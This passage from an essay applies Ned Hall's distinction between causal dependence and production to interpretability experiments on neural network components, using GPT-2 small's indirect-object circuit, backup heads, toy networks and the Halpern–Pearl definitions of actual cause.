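# Dependence and production: two concepts of causation applied to neural network components

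## Two questions about a component: would the output change without it, and did it carry the answer?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Much of its evidence comes from experiments in which researchers switch a part off, or swap its output for another, and see how this affects the network's answer. It is natural to describe the results using the word "cause", which can refer to two different relations.

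A component can carry the answer even if the output would barely change without it. This happens in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced that prediction to a few parts called attention heads, which copy the name from early in the sentence to the end, where the model has to produce the next word. When they removed those heads, the score barely fell, because other heads that had contributed little until then supplied the name instead.

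The output would hardly have changed without the copying heads, but according to the tracing evidence, those heads did carry the answer in the actual run.

The philosopher Ned Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), calls these relations dependence and production and argues that they are separate concepts. An effect depends on a cause if it would not have occurred, or would have been different, without the cause. A bottle's shattering depends on Suzy's throw if the bottle would have stayed whole without it. A cause produces an effect if it helps bring the effect about through a connected chain of intermediate events. Suzy's throw produces the shattering if her rock leaves her hand, crosses the gap and breaks the glass.

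Dependence and production usually go together. Hall's example separates them by adding Billy, who throws just as accurately a split second later. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it. Her throw therefore produced the shattering, but the shattering did not depend on it. *De Facto Dependence*, an article in the *Journal of Philosophy*, uses the same pair with a window and adds that the facts about dependence are the same for both throws. Either throw alone would have broken the window, so dependence cannot identify which one broke it.

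Philosophers call this arrangement preemption, in which one cause brings about the effect and a backup would have done so in its absence. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-2's copying heads to Suzy and their replacements to Billy. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, also classes the replacements as a case of preemption. Mueller first tells the story with both rocks thrown at the same moment, which is instead symmetric overdetermination, where two causes act at once and each is sufficient. For the heads, Mueller switches to the version in which Suzy's rock lands first. The further claim that the copying heads produced "Mary" in Hall's sense is an inference from the parallel, and it depends on the name having a traceable route through them.

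Mueller considers whether the puzzle goes away because a score can fall by degrees, whereas a bottle either breaks or doesn't, and concludes that it remains. A component may strongly influence the next one and still show a small effect on the output if it also triggers something that cancels that influence. Researchers also commonly apply a cut-off to the measured effects, which turns the degrees back into a yes or a no. So finding no change after removing a component is weak evidence that it did nothing. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the same point in general terms, noting that the behaviour may have had more causes than it needed.

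### From tokens to a prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score for coming next, the logit. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The division cancels when one compares two tokens, which leaves

$$\frac{p(\text{Mary})}{p(\text{John})} = e^{\,\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})}.$$

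The exponent is the logit difference, the score of the correct next token minus the score of a chosen wrong one. When it is zero, the model gives both names the same probability.

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation in three phases. An embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the token's position. A stack of layers then modifies these vectors, and an unembedding converts the final one into logits. Each layer holds several attention heads and one feed-forward network, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). A component is any part that researchers can intervene on separately, and the attention heads and MLPs are the components that matter most here.

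Components do not pass their results straight to one another. Each reads from a running sum of vectors, the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress how simple the resulting structure is. At any token position, the stream that reaches the end is

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} h + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m.$$

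A component's output stays in the residual stream unless a later component writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons cancel earlier outputs in this way.

A token's logit is the dot product of the final stream with a vector belonging to that token, as *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) sets out for small models without MLPs. The stream is a sum of component outputs, and a dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products, so the logit difference splits into one share per component. These shares help trace where an answer came from. Real models rescale the stream just before the unembedding, by an amount that depends on the whole stream, so the shares add up exactly only if that scale stays fixed.

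An attention head moves information from one token position to another. At the position where it writes, it computes a query from the stream; at every position up to that one, it computes a key and a value. The match between query and key sets how much weight each position gets, and the values supply what the head copies from there:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

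Here $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key, $d_k$ is their dimension, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. If a head at the final "to" puts nearly all its weight on "Mary", its output is roughly $W_O W_V$ applied to the stream at "Mary". If those matrices preserve the identity of a name, the head has copied "Mary" to the end of the sentence. Where the head attends is separate from what it copies, so another component can redirect the head by changing its queries without changing how it copies.

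An MLP layer processes each position independently. It computes $W_{\text{down}}\, f(W_{\text{up}}^{\top} x)$, where $f$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately, and each entry corresponds to one neuron. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes a common reading of this formula as a store of keys and values. On that reading, each neuron has a key, a direction in the stream that activates it, and a value, a vector that it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. Individual neurons can also serve as components. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for tracing a model's computation neuron by neuron.

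The order of operations limits which components can compensate for which. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none of them can respond to a change in another. Components in later layers can respond, and so can the same layer's MLP in most current models, where it reads the residual stream after the heads have written to it.

### Setting a node by hand

Each component's output is a fixed function of what came before it, so the network is a causal graph, with components as nodes and an arrow wherever one feeds into another. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes this in the standard terms of causal models, with the prompt as the outside conditions that determine the activations and the output. Intervening on a node means replacing its function with a constant. The node's inputs then no longer affect it, and its new value spreads forward along the arrows out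 of it.

Researchers can rerun a neural network on the same sentence with a single node altered, read off every other value, and repeat this as often as they like, whereas nobody can replay the breaking of the bottle with Suzy's throw prevented and everything else unchanged. McGrath and colleagues point out that researchers also know the network's full causal model, down to the individual parameter. They can therefore work out what would happen under any intervention, but they still have to decide which intervention answers the question of what caused the output. McGrath and colleagues raise this problem when they ask whether responsibility lies with the component that has the effect in the intact network or with those that compensate once it is gone.

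Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value that lacks the information the output carried on this input, such as zero, an average over other prompts, or the component's output on a different prompt. A component's total effect is the change in the model's output when researchers ablate the component and let later components change in response. Its direct effect is the part of its influence that reaches the output without passing through later components. Researchers isolate the direct effect by freezing those later components at their values from the unaltered run.

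The total and direct effects can differ in a network of only three nodes. Suppose component A writes 3 in favour of the right answer, and a later component B reads A and writes $\max(0,\, 2 - A)$, which is 0 whenever A is at least 2. The output Y is the sum of the two.

| Run | A | B | Y | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything alone | 3 | 0 | 3 | |
| Ablate A, let B react | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 (total effect) |
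| Ablate A, freeze B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 (direct effect) |

The gap of 2 is the amount by which B compensates when A is ablated. This is self-repair, in which later components offset part of the damage done by an ablation. A therefore looks a third as important when measured by its total effect as when measured by its direct effect. In a toy model by McGrath and colleagues, the second component writes exactly what the first no longer writes, so the total effect of ablating the first is zero.

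Total effect measures dependence more or less by definition, but direct effect is only loose evidence of production. If a component C affects the output only through a later component, A, its direct effect is zero even though it may carry the answer. The opposite error can occur in McGrath and colleagues' second toy model, erasure, where the later component always writes the negative of what the first writes. The first component then has a large direct effect, but the output is zero whatever it does, so it has produced none of the output. A direct effect shows that a component wrote towards the answer, but one has to check separately whether what it wrote reached the output.

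### The indirect object task

Wang and colleagues call the task in the sentence about Mary and John indirect object identification. An opening clause names two people, the main clause repeats one name as the subject, who gives something away, and the model has to supply the other name, the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences by filling 15 templates, with either name first, from a list of 100 single-token English first names. They scored the model by the logit difference between the indirect object and the subject.

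Over more than 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averages a logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. It ranks the right name higher in 99.3% of cases. It gives that name an average probability of only 49%, because many other words could follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference compares only the two names.

A short procedure is enough for the task: find the names so far, discard the one that occurs twice, output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit, a subset of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour, that implements it with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They left the MLP layers untouched in these experiments. A head's label gives its layer and then its number within the layer, both counted from zero. Four types come up again and again in work on redundancy:

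- Name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and write that name towards the output.
- Backup name movers, eight heads in all, contribute little in the intact model and more once researchers remove the name movers.
- Negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to names, but write against the name they attend to and so lower its score.
- S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) change the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John", the subject.

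The remaining heads detect that "John" has appeared twice and pass this information to the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues found the name movers with path patching, which changes what one component sends along chosen routes while other routes keep their original values.

"Backup name mover" is a label for a result, and the eight heads with that label behave differently. Four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to "John". Their positions in the network also differ, which matters for the comparison with Billy. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in layer 9, alongside two of the name movers and ahead of the third, so removing the name movers cannot change what these two heads compute. If they affect the output more afterwards, it is because later steps give more weight to what they were already writing. The other six are in layers 10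 and 11, where a head can read a stream that lacks the name movers' contribution and write something different in response.

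## The philosophical case for two concepts of causation

Comparing backup heads with Billy assumes that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter. On the simplest theory of causation, it didn't, because the bottle would have shattered without it. Hall considers how defenders of that theory could repair it and argues that the repairs rely on principles that contradict the theory.

### Where the simple theory fails

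On the simple counterfactual analysis, an event $c$ is a cause of a separate event $e$ if both occur and $e$ would not have occurred without $c$. Hall deliberately uses "cause" in an inclusive sense, so the causes of a forest fire include the lightning and also the oxygen and dry wood, which people don't usually mention.

To work out what would have happened without $c$, he takes the state of the world at the moment $c$ occurred, changes it just enough to remove $c$, and applies the laws of nature to determine what happens afterwards. Ablating a component and letting later components react works the same way. Because the past stays as it was, one cannot reason backwards from a missing effect to a missing cause. Allowing that inference would make effects count as causes of their own causes.

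Hall illustrates the first problem with a "neuron diagram", a drawing of events that trigger or block one another. Despite the name, it does not depict an artificial neural network. Neurons $a$ and $c$ fire at the same time. The firing of $c$ makes $d$ fire, which makes $e$ fire. Neuron $a$ would have made $e$ fire through another neuron, $b$, but $c$ also blocks $b$. Clearly $c$ caused $e$ to fire, yet $e$ would have fired even if $c$ had not. This is early preemption, in which the main cause cuts off the backup before the effect occurs.

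The theory can handle this case with a small change, which is to count $c$ as a cause of $e$ whenever a chain of dependences leads from $c$ to $e$, even if $e$ does not depend on $c$ directly. Here, $d$ depends on $c$, and $e$ depends on $d$ because $c$ has already blocked $b$ by the time $d$ fires.

The change doesn't help with Suzy and Billy. Theirs is a case of late preemption, where the backup is still under way when the effect occurs. The shattering doesn't depend on any later stage of Suzy's rock's flight either, so no chain of dependence links her throw to the shattering.

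If the exact time and manner of the shattering matter, then it did depend on Suzy's throw, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later and slightly differently. But by that standard the shattering also depends on a gust of wind that nudges her rock, and Hall does not count the gust as a cause. He also takes a stronger counterexample from the philosopher Steve Yablo. Suppose Billy throws a Smart Rock, with sensors, a computer and its own propulsion, programmed to ensure that the bottle shatters exactly when and how it actually does. Suzy's throw is perfect, so the Smart Rock never intervenes. If her rock had strayed at any point, the Smart Rock would have produced an identical shattering. Suzy's throw therefore shatters the bottle even though it makes no difference to whether, when or how the bottle shatters.

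Two repairs remain. One is to point out that an unbroken series of events in space and time connects Suzy's throw to the shattering, while no such series connects Billy's. The other comes from David Lewis, who developed the modern counterfactual theory. If Billy had been absent, the sequence from Suzy's throw to the broken glass would have been just the same, and it would plainly have been causal. Billy's presence shouldn't change that. Hall thinks both ideas are promising, but neither follows from the claim that causation is dependence.

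### Five principles and a bomber

The repairs rely on the first three of the following theses, and the counterfactual theory relies on the fourth. Hall adds the fifth because people routinely treat failures to act as causes.

- **Transitivity:** if $c$ causes $d$ and $d$ causes $e$, then $c$ causes $e$.
- **Locality:** a series of intermediate causes, without gaps in space or time, connects every cause to its effect.
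- **Intrinsicness:** take an effect together with all its causes back to some earlier time. In any copy of that structure of events, under the same laws, the copies of the causes also cause the copy of the effect, whatever the surroundings.
- **Dependence:** if $e$ would not have occurred without a distinct event $c$, then $c$ is a cause of $e$.
- **Omissions:** the failure of an event to occur can be a cause or an effect.

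Hall tests them on a wartime story. Suzy is flying a bomber to its target, and Billy escorts her in a fighter. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot down Suzy, and she drops her bombs. This is called double prevention because Billy prevented something that would have prevented the bombing. The bombing depends on his shot, so by the fourth thesis his shot is one of its causes. When Hall asked people informally whether it was, they disagreed. He argues that each of the first three theses counts against calling the shot a cause.

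Locality fails because the dogfight takes place hundreds of miles from Suzy and nothing travels from it to her. A defender of locality might fill the gap with absences, such as the enemy's not approaching and not firing. Hall replies that even if absences have locations, these need not include the place where Suzy actually flew, since she might have swerved if the enemy had come after her. Calling Billy's shot action at a distance would also make that notion nearly useless, because it would then include ordinary cases where one collision prevents a second that would have prevented a third.

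To show the conflict with Intrinsicness, Hall adds that the enemy pilot was waiting for radio orders and that his base would have told him to attack the nearest target. If the base would have called him home instead, Suzy's flight, Billy's shot and the crash could still be exactly the same. But the bombing would no longer depend on Billy's shot, because the enemy would never have been a threat. To keep Intrinsicness, one would have to count the intentions of the officers at the base among the causes of the bombing, which Hall calls ridiculous.

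Transitivity leads to the strangest result. The enemy pilot woke up that morning because his alarm clock rang. Without it he would not have been in the air, and Billy would not have shot at him. The bombing depends on the shot and the shot depends on the alarm, so by transitivity the alarm helped cause the bombing, although all it did was create a threat that Billy then removed. In another of Hall's examples, Billy runs to stop Suzy from breaking a window, trips, and arrives too late. The breaking depends on his tripping, and his tripping depends on his running, so his attempt to save the window counts as a cause of its breaking.

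Counting omissions as causes creates the same three conflicts. For example, if the enemy's absence is a cause of the bombing, it too acts across a gap.

Hall concludes that all five theses are true, but not of the same relation. Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness describe production, while Dependence and Omissions describe dependence. Some of the cases that troubled the simple theory are then cases of production without dependence, and others are cases of dependence without production.

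| Candidate cause and effect | Does it produce the effect? | Does the effect depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw and the shattering, with Billy absent | Yes | Yes |
| Suzy's throw and the shattering, with Billy a split second behind | Yes | No |
| Billy's throw and the shattering, in the same case | No | No |
| Billy's shot and the bombing | No | Yes |

The distinction also makes sense of an older puzzle, in which heavy rain in April keeps a forest from burning in May, and it burns in June instead. The June fire depends on the rain, because without it the wood would already have burned. But it sounds absurd to say that the rain caused the fire, because the rain did not produce it.

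Some philosophers will find two concepts of causation excessive. Hall agrees that one should begin by looking for a single concept, just as someone who has lost their keys should first search the tidy, well-lit part of the room. This is a good way to search, but it gives no reason to think that a single concept will be found.

### An analysis of production

Hall thinks dependence needs little further analysis because it is the counterfactual relation. Production is harder to analyze, and he offers an account of it that he calls speculative and restricts to cases with deterministic laws, no backward causation, and no action across a gap in time.

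The account starts by defining sufficiency. A set $S$ of events at time $t$ is sufficient for a later event $e$ if $e$'s occurrence follows from three premises: the laws of nature, that every member of $S$ occurs at $t$, and that nothing else occurs at $t$. The set is minimally sufficient if no smaller set within it is sufficient. The third premise is usually false, but it isolates what the members of $S$ would do by themselves.

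When Suzy throws alone, the only minimally sufficient set for the shattering consists of her rock's flight, leaving aside background conditions such as the presence of the bottle. When Billy throws too, there are two such sets, one with Suzy's rock and one with Billy's, so sufficiency alone doesn't determine which rock broke the bottle.

Hall's "blueprint" strategy avoids this problem by first identifying producers only in clean cases, where there is exactly one minimally sufficient set at every moment. These cases are the blueprints. If a sequence of events in a messier case matches a blueprint, then by Intrinsicness its events stand in the same production relations as their counterparts in the blueprint, and by Transitivity short chains of production combine into longer ones.

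If only Suzy throws, her throw, the flight of her rock and its impact form a clean history of the shattering. The same sequence occurs when Billy also throws, so her throw is a producer in that case too. If only Billy throws, the clean history includes his rock striking an intact bottle. This does not happen when both throw, so his throw is not a producer. In the bomber case, Suzy's flight is sufficient for the bombing on its own, because supposing that nothing else occurs also removes the enemy. Billy's shot adds nothing to that sufficient set, so it is not a producer. Omissions cannot be producers either, since the sets contain only genuine events.

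Hall revised this first version because of two difficulties. First, it can miss a producer. Suppose neuron $e$ fires only if it receives two signals, and $a$ and $c$ both help to produce its firing. If $c$ would have led to both signals without $a$, the only minimally sufficient set is $\{c\}$, which leaves out $a$. Second, the set can include an event that is not a producer. Suppose $c$ starts a process that leads to $e$ but also sets off a threat to $e$, and $a$ blocks the threat. Because the threat comes from $c$, it remains even if we suppose that nothing else occurs. The minimally sufficient set is therefore $\{a, c\}$, although $a$ only stopped something that would have prevented $e$.

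His solution is to check the producers he finds directly against those he finds by tracing back one step at a time. Let $S_0$ and $S_1$ be the minimally sufficient sets for $e$ at an earlier and a later time. Each event $x$ in $S_1$ must have a unique minimally sufficient set of its own at the earlier time, $M_0(x)$, and together these must make up $S_0$:

$$S_0 = \bigcup_{x \in S_1} M_0(x).$$

In the first problem case, tracing back from the intermediate events leads to $a$, which $S_0$ lacks. In the second, $S_0$ contains $a$, but tracing back never reaches it. Neither case can serve as a blueprint as it stands. If a history passes the check at every pair of times, Hall calls it a pure causal history. An event is a proximate cause of $e$ if the two belong to a structure that matches such a history. It is a producer of $e$ if a chain of proximate causes leads from it to $e$.

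The analysis also explains why production and dependence so often coincide. In a clean case, the events left after removing a producer are not sufficient for the effect, so the effect does not occur unless whatever replaces the producer happens to bring it about. For example, Hall imagines that if Suzy had not thrown, her hand would have dropped onto a switch and launched a brick at the window. Such arrangements are rare in everyday life, so dependence is usually a good guide to production.

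### Production as the transfer of a physical quantity

Other philosophers look to physics for an account of production. *Metaphysics of Causation* (Kistler, 2025) traces how this approach developed. Wesley Salmon proposed that a process is causal if it can transmit a mark, meaning a local change that persists along the process. When a rotating projector sweeps a spot of light across a wall, a red filter placed in the beam at one point colours the spot there, but the spot does not stay red as it moves on. By this test, the moving spot is not a causal process, but the light travelling from the projector to the wall is. However, the test wrongly counts a car's shadow as a causal process, because if a passenger holds a flag out of the window, the shadow carries the mark of the flag along the wall.

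The later conserved-quantity theory of Salmon and Phil Dowe is based instead on quantities such as energy and momentum. Causal processes possess these quantities and exchange them when they interact. This gives the right answer for the bottle, because Suzy's rock transfers momentum to it and Billy's does not.

Kistler reviews several objections. Nearby objects constantly exchange light, so the theory seems to imply far too many causes. Energy conservation also has no generally valid form in general relativity. In double prevention, where a cause prevents something that would have prevented the effect, nothing need pass from cause to effect. A standard example comes from the bacterium *E. coli*, which makes the enzymes that digest lactose only when lactose is present. A molecule derived from lactose starts production of the enzymes by disabling a repressor that would otherwise keep the relevant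 genes switched off.

Dowe accepts that omissions and preventions are not genuine causation and calls them "quasi-causation". By his own account, this includes drowning someone, since holding a person's head under water prevents them from getting oxygen. De Vreese and Weber (2008), in *Confusion and Bad Arguments in the Conceptual Analysis of Causation*, accuse Dowe of rejecting rival theories when they conflict with ordinary judgements, but rejecting the judgements when they conflict with his own theory. Hall can agree that nothing was produced in such cases and still call them causation, in the sense of dependence. His analysis of production also needs only events and laws that link them, not a quantity that passes from one event to the next.

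### What each concept is for

Hall argues that dependence is the concept of causation we need for making decisions. Suppose all you want is for your team to win. If you stay on the bench, it will certainly win. If you play, it will probably lose, but if it wins, you will have helped to produce the win. You should obviously stay on the bench, even though you then have no chance of helping to produce the win. Production can matter to a decision if you care about having contributed. Contributing is then part of the outcome you want, and you still have to ask how that outcome depends on your choice.

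Explanations use both concepts, but to answer different questions. If someone asks what led up to the window breaking, the answer is Suzy's throw. If they ask why it broke given that Billy was running to stop her, the answer is that he tripped, and mentioning the throw would be misleading. The difference is easy to miss because "Why did the window break?" can express either question.

Production also has uses on its own. Hall argues that an electron persists through time only if its earlier stages help produce its later ones. If an earlier electron merely prevented something that would have prevented a later electron from appearing, the two would not be the same particle.

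### What Hall leaves open

The blueprint strategy has to allow imperfect matches. When Billy also throws, for example, his rock's gravity slightly changes the path of Suzy's. Hall does not settle how close a match has to be. This is a gap in his analysis of production, but not in his argument for the distinction, because the conflicts between Dependence and Intrinsicness arise even for perfect copies.

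The grouping of the theses is less secure. Hall's cases show that Dependence and Omissions each conflict with each of the other three theses, but it doesn't follow that there are exactly two relations or that the theses should be grouped this way. Hall concedes this and says he has no positive argument for the grouping, just a strong hunch that omissions can be causes only in the sense of dependence. He adopts the grouping as the most conservative working hypothesis because he has found no conflict within either group.

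Some cases fit neither concept. Suppose a second escort would have shot down the enemy if Billy had failed. Billy's shot does not produce the bombing, and now the bombing doesn't depend on it either, yet people still want to give him some of the credit. They no longer want to if the second escort is replaced by an invulnerable shield around Suzy's plane. Hall suggests that people hold fixed that the second escort did not fire, much as one might freeze a backup component, and the bombing then does depend on Billy's shot. This is harder to do with the shield, because it is harder to imagine it in place but not working. Hall is unsure whether this suggestion succeeds.

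Verdicts about production can also change with the level of detail. For example, a device might fire only when it receives signals from both $c$ and $d$, so both seem to help produce its output. But inside the device, the signal from $d$ might merely block something that would have blocked the signal from $c$. At that level of detail, $d$ is a double preventer and does not help produce the output. Hall accepts both verdicts, each relative to a level of description.

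In *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, Gallow defines production as follows: $C$ produces $E$ if an uninterrupted process carries non-inertial states, roughly departures from a default, from $C$ to $E$. Whether this holds can depend on which inessential variables a causal model includes. Gallow therefore treats causation as a generalisation of production that gives the same results when one removes such variables. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther consider the theory in Gallow's *A Model-Invariant Theory of Causation* (2021) the strongest competitor to their own.

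### Is there only one concept after all?

Abrams, in *Productive Causation*, accepts that production and dependence are distinct but argues that only production is causation. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, its death depends on the gardener's failure, but it depends just as much on the Queen of England's failure to water it. Abrams says that neither the gardener nor the Queen caused the death. A biochemical process did, and one can fully describe that process without mentioning anyone who failed to stop it. The gardener differs from the Queen in having a duty to water the plant, which bears on responsibility and not on causation.

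Hall anticipated this view and grants that production seems the more central notion. He replies that dependence plays so much of the role we expect of a causal relation, in explanation and decision, that we should call it causation too. Abrams answers that explanations in logic and mathematics also cite dependence, so its role in explanation doesn't make it causal. This is a fair point against one of Hall's reasons. But Abrams keeps both relations and gives them different roles, so the dispute is over which of them should be called causation. We can ask which relation an experiment detects without settling that.

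Strevens (2013), in *Causality Reunified*, gives Hall a different answer. He holds that causation is one thing that people talk about at two levels, which his lecture *Causal Reality* describes as more concrete and more abstract. In a passage that Abrams quotes, Strevens compares facts about difference-making to facts about a centre of mass, which summarise how the underlying mass is distributed. Hall replies that it matters little whether there are two concepts or two kinds of one thing. A mother may be the woman who supplied the egg, gave birth or raised the child, and he doesn't know whether that makes three concepts. He insists only that production and dependence have different criteria and need different analyses, and Strevens's two levels do not rule that out.

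Kistler also wants to combine the two ideas without treating "cause" as ambiguous. On the view he sets out, "Bob's coughing caused Carol's waking" is true because a physical process connects the two events and because coughing, as a type of event, makes a difference to waking. Suzy's throw meets both conditions, since throwing rocks at bottles generally makes a difference to whether they shatter. Billy's shot at the enemy seems to fail the physical-process condition, so Hall could object that this view leaves out the cases that led Hall to recognise dependence as causation in its own right.

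De Vreese and Weber judge Hall's argument methodologically sound but don't conclude that he is right. They show what a critic would have to do and discuss two who have tried. James Woodward argues that biologists simply call the lactose-derived molecule a cause of enzyme production, so a second concept is unnecessary. De Vreese and Weber point out that biologists call this negative control and distinguish it from positive control, in which a molecule switches genes on directly, so biologists recognise two ways of causing.

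Francis Longworth objects that Hall's two relations count too many things as causes. Billy is driving steadily along an empty highway when a drunk driver runs a red light and hits his car. The accident would not have happened if Billy had not been there, but few people would call his driving a cause of it. Hall can answer that Billy's driving is a cause in his inclusive sense, just as oxygen is a cause of a forest fire, and that people leave it out because they are interested in other causes.

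McDonnell, in *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, thinks philosophers have confused two concepts, but draws a different distinction, between making any difference at all to an event and making the particular difference that people care about. When eight soldiers shoot a prisoner and each shot is lethal, all eight contribute to the death, but none makes the difference between life and death. The distinction fits the firing squad well, but the Smart Rock is harder to explain this way, because Suzy's throw breaks the bottle without making any difference to the shattering.

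Clarke raises a more general challenge in *Why Your Causal Intuitions are Corrupt*, arguing that no coherent theory can respect people's typical judgements both about preemption and about cases in which an event creates a threat and also removes it, as the enemy's alarm clock does. Hall's argument draws on both kinds of judgement. He could reply that they concern different relations, but Clarke's argument assumes nothing about the nature of causation, so dividing the concept may not avoid it.

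The most developed alternative is the compromise in *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation*, where Beckers and Vennekens define a cause as an event that produced the effect and whose absence would not also have produced it. Their notion of production is broader than Hall's and gives up Locality, because it allows omissions as links in the chain. Billy's shot therefore counts as producing the bombing. The second condition excludes the alarm clock, because if it had not rung, the enemy would have stayed in bed, and his absence would also have led to the bombing.

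Beckers and Vennekens say that Hall adopted two concepts of causation because he could not find a compromise between dependence and production, and that he abandoned this view in 2007. But their definition does not make the distinction redundant, because they treat production as the answer to "How?", dependence as the answer to "What if?" and causation as the answer to "Why?".

The compromise departs from the usual verdict when backups are reliable. Suppose Billy will throw only if Suzy doesn't, and he cannot miss. Her not throwing would then also have produced the shattering, through Billy, so her throw does not count as a cause under this definition. Beckers and Vennekens recover the usual verdict by allowing for the possibility that Billy misses. On Hall's analysis, Suzy's throw produced the shattering however good Billy's aim is.

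## What each causal structure predicts in a small network

Hall's cases can be rebuilt as networks of two or three parts, small enough that one can work out what each laboratory test would show. In the four networks below, every part outputs 0 or 1, and the input is on, so the output Y is 1. Removing a part means setting its output to 0.

- Single carrier: $Y = A$, with $A = 1$.
- Symmetric overdetermination: $Y = \min(1,\, A + B)$, with $A = B = 1$.
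- Preemption: $B = 1 - A$ and $Y = A + B$, so $A = 1$ and $B = 0$.
- Double prevention: $E = 1 - C$ and $Y = A(1 - E)$, with $A = C = 1$ and so $E = 0$.

A represents Suzy in every network. B represents Billy, who throws at the same moment as Suzy in the symmetric network and stands by in the preemption network. In the double prevention network, E represents the enemy pilot and C represents the shot that stops him. The table gives the change in Y after each removal.

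| Network | Part | Remove it, let the rest react | Remove it, freeze the rest | Remove it with another part | What it writes to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single carrier | A | −1 | −1 | (no other part) | 1 |
| Symmetric overdetermination | A or B | 0 | 0 | −1 (A and B) | 1 |
| Preemption | A | 0 | −1 | −1 (A and B) | 1 |
| Preemption | B | 0 | 0 | −1 (A and B) | 0 |
| Double prevention | A | −1 | −1 | −1 (A and C) | 1 |
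| Double prevention | C | −1 | 0 | 0 (C and E) | nothing |

Sorting these parts by Hall's two concepts is an inference from his examples. Mueller applies the examples to neural networks and discusses dependence at length, but doesn't contrast it with production. If the inference is right, the single carrier produces Y and Y depends on it. In the symmetric network, A and B both produce Y, because either could have produced it alone in the same way, but Y depends on neither. In the preemption network, only A produces Y, but Y doesn't depend on it. In the double prevention network, Y depends on both A and C, but only A produces it.

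### Removing, freezing and injecting

Removing A leaves Y at 1 in both the symmetric and the preemption network, but for different reasons. In the preemption network, B switches on when A is removed. Freezing B at its original value of 0 prevents this, so Y falls to 0. In the symmetric network, B is already at 1, so freezing it there leaves Y at 1 and A's contribution still hidden. Y falls to 0 only when both A and B are removed.

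Joint removal can't replace freezing, because it gives −1 in both networks and so doesn't show whether B was already active or only a backup. It does help distinguish C from an early link in an ordinary chain, since both give −1 when the rest of the network reacts and 0 when the rest is frozen. If A feeds a part M and M alone feeds Y, freezing M completely hides A's effect on Y. But removing A and M together leaves Y at 0, whereas removing C and E together leaves Y at 1, because once the threat is gone, nothing needs to stop it.

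Another way to find symmetric causes is to start from a run in which the input is off and Y is 0, then switch on one part at a time. In the symmetric network, injecting a 1 into either A or B alone raises Y to 1. The preemption network gives the same result if B, like A, turns on only when the input is on. Injection therefore also picks out the backup, which did nothing in the original run. It shows what a part can do, so one still has to check whether the part was active when the network gave its answer.

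Double prevention is harder to find by injection. If E is on even without input, raising Y requires injecting both A and C. If E also needs the input, injecting A is enough and injecting C has no effect.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) generalizes this lesson by describing circuits as combinations of logic gates. It compares "noising", which puts corrupted values into a normal run, with "denoising", which puts normal values into a corrupted run. Noising finds every input to an AND gate but not every input to an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. Both methods find every input to an ADDER gate, which sums its inputs. The symmetric network is an OR gate. The double prevention network with E on by default is an AND gate, since Y is then 1 only if A and C are both 1.

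The same work proves that the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour as well as possible needs only one connection from each OR gate. Researchers who look for this circuit therefore tend to leave out one of two symmetric causes, even if their measurements are perfect.

### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

Freezing and joint removal also appear in the best-known formal definitions of an "actual cause", meaning a cause of one particular event as opposed to a general tendency such as smoking causing cancer. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, describe a situation by a set of variables and an equation for each, just as the four networks do. Let $X$ be one or more variables with actual values $x$, and let $\varphi$ be the effect. Then $X = x$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

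1. $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both hold in the actual situation.
2. There is a set $W$ of other variables, with values $w$, and an alternative value $x'$ such that:
   - (a) setting $X$ to $x'$ and $W$ to $w$ makes $\varphi$ false;
   - (b) with $X$ kept at $x$, $\varphi$ stays true when one sets any part of $W$ to $w$, even if one also returns any of the remaining variables to their actual values.
3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

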